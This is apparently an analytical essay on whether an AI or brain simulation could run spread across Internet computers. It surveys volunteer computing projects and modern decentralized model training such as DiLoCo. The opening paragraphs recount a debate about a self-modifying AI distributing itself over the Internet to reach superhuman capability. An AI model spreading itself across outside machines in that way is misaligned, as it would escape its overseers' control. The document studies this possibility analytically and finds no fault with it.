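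His claim that adding machines eventually makes things worse is less convincing here. Each new home computer would have brought its own modem, so doubling the number of computers would have roughly halved the time needed to send scattered spikes. The gains would have shrunk as latency took up more of the time, and disconnections would have become more frequent, but 10 million machines would not obviously have been past the point where adding more made things worse.

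If an AI is free to change its design, the spike traffic is irrelevant, and whether it could be split across the Internet depends on how much its parts need to communicate. Rogers assumed they would need to communicate constantly. Yudkowsky assumed that a clever enough program could arrange its thinking so that they rarely needed to. Neither had a working AI to measure, so Finney's view that nobody knew was the best supported. Goertzel's examples show that some useful work could be done on remote machines, but not that this work would have been enough to make the system superhuman.

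Finney's circularity is also a problem only for such an AI, since human programmers would divide up an emulation in advance. Yudkowsky answered that software was probably a tighter constraint than hardware. If progress was smooth, he expected an AI to become good enough to take off using the Internet only a month or two before it could do so on the fastest supercomputer. He gave no evidence for this estimate. But if he was right, the Internet's computing power would have had very little effect on whether superhuman AI arrived, and would have changed the date by only a few months.

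## What distributed computing over the Internet has achieved

From 1996 on, volunteers lent their computers to several large calculations over the Internet, and the organisers recorded how much work the computers did. These volunteer computing projects all ran in much the same way. A free program on the volunteer's computer fetched a piece of work from a central server, did it in the processor's spare time, and sent back the result.

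### Primes, keys and radio signals

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) looks for prime numbers that are one less than a power of two. George Woltman, a programmer, founded it in January 1996. About a year later, the mathematics magazine Plus reported that more than 700 people had taken part. According to GIMPS (1999), the network had 21,500 computers in June 1999 and about half the measured speed of ASCI Red. By December 2001 it had reached 2 trillion calculations a second, according to GIMPS (2001).

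The volunteers of distributed.net started in 1997. They entered contests in which RSA Laboratories, part of an encryption company, offered prizes for finding a secret key by trying possible keys one after another. *Project RC5* says their first success, a 56-bit key found that October, took 250 days. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* puts their top speed in that contest at 7 billion keys a second.

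Distributed.net took 1,757 days, until 2002, to find a 64-bit key, which has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit key. On its best day, the project tried 270 billion keys a second. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002) equates this rate with nearly half a million PCs with 200-megahertz processors, which together would run about 10^14 clock cycles a second. If each cycle performed one operation, that would match Moravec's estimate for a human brain.

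SETI@home searches recordings from a radio telescope for signals from other civilisations. Its developers released the program in May 1999, and about 200,000 people ran it within a week.

| Project | Start | Size | Speed | One piece of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMPS | January 1996 | 21,500 computers in June 1999 | 7.2 × 10^11 calculations a second | One number to test, about three weeks on a 350-megahertz PC |
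| distributed.net | 1997 | 331,252 people in the 64-bit contest | 10^11 keys a second on average in that contest | 268 million keys, about 90 minutes on a 90-megahertz PC |
| SETI@home | May 1999 | 3.9 million people signed up by August 2002 | 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in the year from July 2001 | 350 kilobytes of recording, about 10 hours on a 500-megahertz PC |

The size of a key-search unit comes from a distributed.net help page, *I'm confused about keys, stats units, nodes, stubs, packets, blocks, work units*. The 90-minute figure comes from an organiser's recollection of his fastest computer in 1997, reproduced in a forum thread, *A real quicky*. As computers got faster, the server bundled up to 32 units so that the computers would request work less often.

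### How much of the Internet's capacity they used

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom mentioned a project that aimed to get 10 trillion operations a second from 100,000 volunteers running a screen saver. He did not name it, but the description fits SETI@home, which David Gedye had proposed in 1995. SETI@home eventually reached 2.7 times the planned speed, but with 39 times as many people as planned. It averaged 7 million operations a second for each person who had signed up, compared with the planned 100 million.

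The computers themselves were not much slower than planned. Ward's *Taking Part in the Search* (2001) lists the results of a team of 142 space enthusiasts that had spent 179 years of processor time on 97,235 work units, or about 16 hours on each. SETI@home's developers put a unit at 3.9 trillion operations, so the average speed was 67 million FLOP/s while the program was running. It may have been lower, because the developers made the program do more work per unit over the years. At that speed, about 400,000 computers running nonstop would have matched the speed of the whole project. Most of the people who signed up must have stopped taking part, or run the program only some of the time.

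Even participating computers were not active throughout a project. Clayton records that 9,500 machines took part in a code-breaking contest that ended in April 2000, but only 5,000 were active at any one time.

SETI@home's speed was about 1/800 of the 2.2 × 10^16 instructions per second estimated for all Internet hosts in January 2000, and the Internet had grown since then. The project sent each work unit to two or three volunteers to catch errors, so it produced distinct results at only 9 to 14 trillion FLOP/s. Its developers thought in 2002 that the Internet had enough computers for about 100 projects of its size. Together, those projects would run at 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly three times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

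The recorded speeds from the 1990s are lower. In mid-1999, GIMPS ran at less than a hundredth of Moravec's figure. The top speed of distributed.net in 1997 corresponds to between 3 × 10^12 and 1.3 × 10^13 ticks a second, depending on how many ticks each key took, or at most about an eighth of his figure.

A purpose-built machine could also beat a network of this size. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used one to search 89 billion keys a second. In a similar contest earlier that year, distributed.net's top speed was 34 billion.

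### Hours of calculation for each download

The example of a brain model split among 10 million home computers assumed that each had a 100-MIPS processor and a modem that carried 4 kilobytes a second. Such a processor can execute 25,000 instructions in the time the modem takes to transfer one byte. A task that needs fewer instructions per byte leaves the processor idle part of the time.

| Task | Operations | Bytes exchanged | Operations per byte |
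|---|---|---|---|
| GIMPS, one test | 2 × 10^14 | About 1,000 | 2 × 10^11 |
| distributed.net, one unit in 1997 | 5 × 10^11 | About 100 | 5 × 10^9 |
| SETI@home, one unit | 3.9 × 10^12 | 351,000 | 1.1 × 10^7 |
| Brain model, each spike sent to 10 other computers | 1.4 × 10^8 | 800,000 | 175 |
| Brain model, each spike sent to 1,000 other computers | 1.4 × 10^8 | 80 million | 1.75 |

The message sizes for the first two projects are guesses, but the messages must have been small, since a number to test or a range of keys takes only a few bytes to specify. The operation count for GIMPS assumes three weeks at 100 million operations a second, and the count for distributed.net assumes one operation per clock tick. The brain rows give one computer's share of a simulated second, excluding packet headers.

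SETI@home performed about 440 times as many operations per byte as it needed to keep the processor busy. The brain model performs too few, by a factor of 140 if its connections are local and 14,000 if they are scattered.

The volunteers' computers in the three projects also didn't communicate with each other, so it didn't matter how long data took to cross the Internet or whether a computer disappeared for a week. Woltman explains in *On the Discovery of the 38th Known Mersenne Prime* that each computer works offline and contacts the server only when it finishes, and that the server reassigns overdue work. In August 1995 Hal Finney, who later took part in the debate about an Internet AI, set a code-breaking challenge that about 200 people solved in 32 hours. Clayton notes that volunteers never returned results for 22% of the possible keys, which they had agreed to check. The others found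 the key anyway, but a brain model could hardly work with 22% of its neurons missing.

A single prime test is poorly suited to being split among computers, because each step needs the result of the one before. The test that found the record prime in June 1999 squared a number of about 7 million binary digits about 7 million times. Sending that number once by modem takes 218 seconds, so if volunteers had passed it on after every squaring, the transfers alone would have taken 48 years. GIMPS avoids this by giving each computer a whole test.

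Bostrom recognised that distributed computing over the Internet suits tasks that are very easy to divide, such as code-breaking. But he thought brain simulations should also be relatively easy to divide, and that huge ones might run over the Internet once it had better links. He was right that many processors can update neurons at the same time, but better links would not have removed the delay in exchanging spikes.

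### Folding@home and Rogers's example

In May 2001, Rogers called protein folding "arguably intractable for all practical purposes", even with all the computing power the Internet could supply.

Volunteers have since contributed a great deal of computing to Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move. Many more people joined during the coronavirus pandemic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus*, the network had 4.6 million processor cores and 435,563 graphics chips when it passed 10^18 FLOP/s. A project statement from 13 April 2020, included in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020), put its speed at about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

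*SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes how more than a million volunteers helped to simulate a total of 0.1 seconds of the motion of the virus's proteins. In the simulations, the protein that attaches the virus to human cells opened much further than experiments had shown. The simulations also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might bind.

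This is weaker evidence against Rogers's example than it first appears. Folding@home had about 100 times the raw capacity estimated for the whole Internet in January 2000, so nobody could have done the same work when he was writing. The researchers also already knew many of the proteins' structures and were studying how they moved, which is easier than working out from scratch how a protein folds.

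Folding@home shows that a problem can be easier to divide than it looks. The atoms in a protein constantly push and pull on one another, so splitting one protein among home computers wouldn't work. Instead, each volunteer's computer simulates a whole protein for a short time, and researchers combine the many short runs into a picture of how the protein behaves. This method wouldn't work for a brain model, because a model of the whole brain wouldn't fit on a volunteer's computer.

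### Training AI models across distant sites

Training a language model seems to need constant communication too. At each step, the program works out from a batch of text how to adjust the model's parameters, and all the chips must receive the adjustment before the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this happens several times a second. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI calculates that over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 8 days, and the whole training about 5,000 years.

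*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to exchange far less data. Each group of computers trains its own copy of the whole model on its own share of the text for 500 steps, without contacting the others. The program then averages the groups' changes, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends that model out for the next 500 steps. Computers within a group still need fast links, but the groups can be far apart.

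Google DeepMind tested DiLoCo with eight groups and a model of 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps. The model trained for another 64,000 steps with only 128 exchanges. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a model that used the same amount of text and computing but exchanged after every step. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. The method also still worked when groups dropped out, but using more than eight brought little further gain. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which was small even in 2023.

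Later methods also send less data in each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) uses 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and sends part of the model at a time while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that this reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with exchanging everything after every step.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model over the Internet. The companies' main reason for linking data centres is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. According to the website Aigazine, NVIDIA has shown that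 it can train a model of 340 billion parameters across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart with no meaningful loss of performance.

Epoch AI lists three of the largest models trained over the Internet as of December 2025: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters, a model from Pluralis Research with 8 billion, and Nous Research's Consilience with 40 billion. Each took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what the largest models overall took. INTELLECT-1's computers typically worked independently for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they were computing 84% of the time. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was still in training on a network with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

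For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Many of them generated practice answers, which other machines scored and used for training. In this kind of training, the machines can generate answers with a version of the model that is a few updates old. In 2001, Yudkowsky suggested a similar way of working for an Internet AI.

### How far this could scale

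Epoch AI doesn't expect slow links to stop these runs from growing. It calculates that sending only a quarter of the changes, as 4-bit numbers, would in theory have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times as large, with about 64 times the computing. The main technical drawback is that averaging many copies wastes some of the work. Using eight groups instead of one is about equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

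Finding enough computers is harder. The computation used in the largest training runs over the Internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for the leading AI companies. At those rates, Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. Folding@home's peak speed, kept up for 100 days, would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the largest networks could grow another 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but Internet runs are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

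### Training a large model on the Internet of 2000

If every Internet host had run continuously for a year from January 2000, together they would have carried out about 7 × 10^23 instructions. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so at one instruction per operation, the hosts would have needed 29 years to train it. All the world's general-purpose computers would have needed more than two years. The hosts' raw capacity would have been enough to train the earlier GPT-3 in about five months, but volunteers contributed only a small part of that capacity. At SETI@home's speed, training GPT-3 would have taken 350 years.

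Memory is a greater obstacle. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every group, and training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: four for the parameter itself, four for its latest adjustment, and eight for two running averages. A PC with 128 megabytes could therefore train a model of about 8 million parameters. Using millions of PCs, each with its own copy, would not have allowed a larger model.

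An office with 50 such PCs on a fast local network could have held a model with 400 million parameters, as many as the largest model in the DiLoCo tests. A 1.5-megabit-a-second Internet line would have been fast enough, because sending the changes to the parameters as 4-bit numbers would have taken about 18 minutes and been needed only once every 500 steps. But at 300 MIPS per PC, each step would have taken 23 hours with batches as large as those in the tests, and 64,000 steps would have taken 170 years. Smaller batches would have been quicker, but the model would still have had only about 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3.

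The alternative is to split each copy among many homes, much as Pluralis does with modern computers. Each copy of GPT-3 would need about 22,000 PCs, so 72 million hosts could hold about 3,300 copies. For every word-piece in the training text, each layer of GPT-3 passes 12,288 numbers to the next, and training sends as many back. At two bytes per number, a modem would take about 12 seconds to transfer the numbers for one word-piece. Each copy would have to process 90 million word-pieces, so the transfers would take at least 35 years.

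Pluralis can compress these messages up to a hundredfold, which would in theory cut the transfers to about four months. But the estimate leaves out the extra traffic from splitting each layer among more than 200 PCs, and it holds only if every host on the Internet takes part and stays connected. Nobody in 2000 had these methods, and without them the network could not have trained a large model in any reasonable time.

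### Why a brain model can't wait

DiLoCo works because training doesn't depend on an exact sequence of steps. Groups of computers that train on different texts mostly learn compatible things about language, so averaging their changes still improves the model. If one group is late or missing, the others lose some useful information, but what they have learned is still valid.

A brain model has to follow one particular sequence of events, because each spike affects what other neurons do next. If each computer simulated its part of the brain in one-millisecond steps and worked alone for 500 steps, that part would get no signals from the others for half a second. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. Neurons would have fired that should have stayed silent, and the program could correct this only by rerunning the half second.

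Averaging doesn't help either. In DiLoCo, each group has the whole model, so the program can average different versions of the same parameter. In the brain example, each computer holds different neurons, so there is nothing to average. Averaging would not work even with several complete copies of the brain, because if a neuron has just fired in one copy and is about to fire in another, the average of the two voltages may not describe either state.

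Running a language model has a similar limit, because each new word-piece depends on the ones before it. Each machine in INTELLECT-2 avoided this limit by writing whole answers on its own. Volunteers could run a brain model in the same way only if each had a computer large enough to hold the entire model. The network could then run many brain models at once, but it would not make any of them faster.
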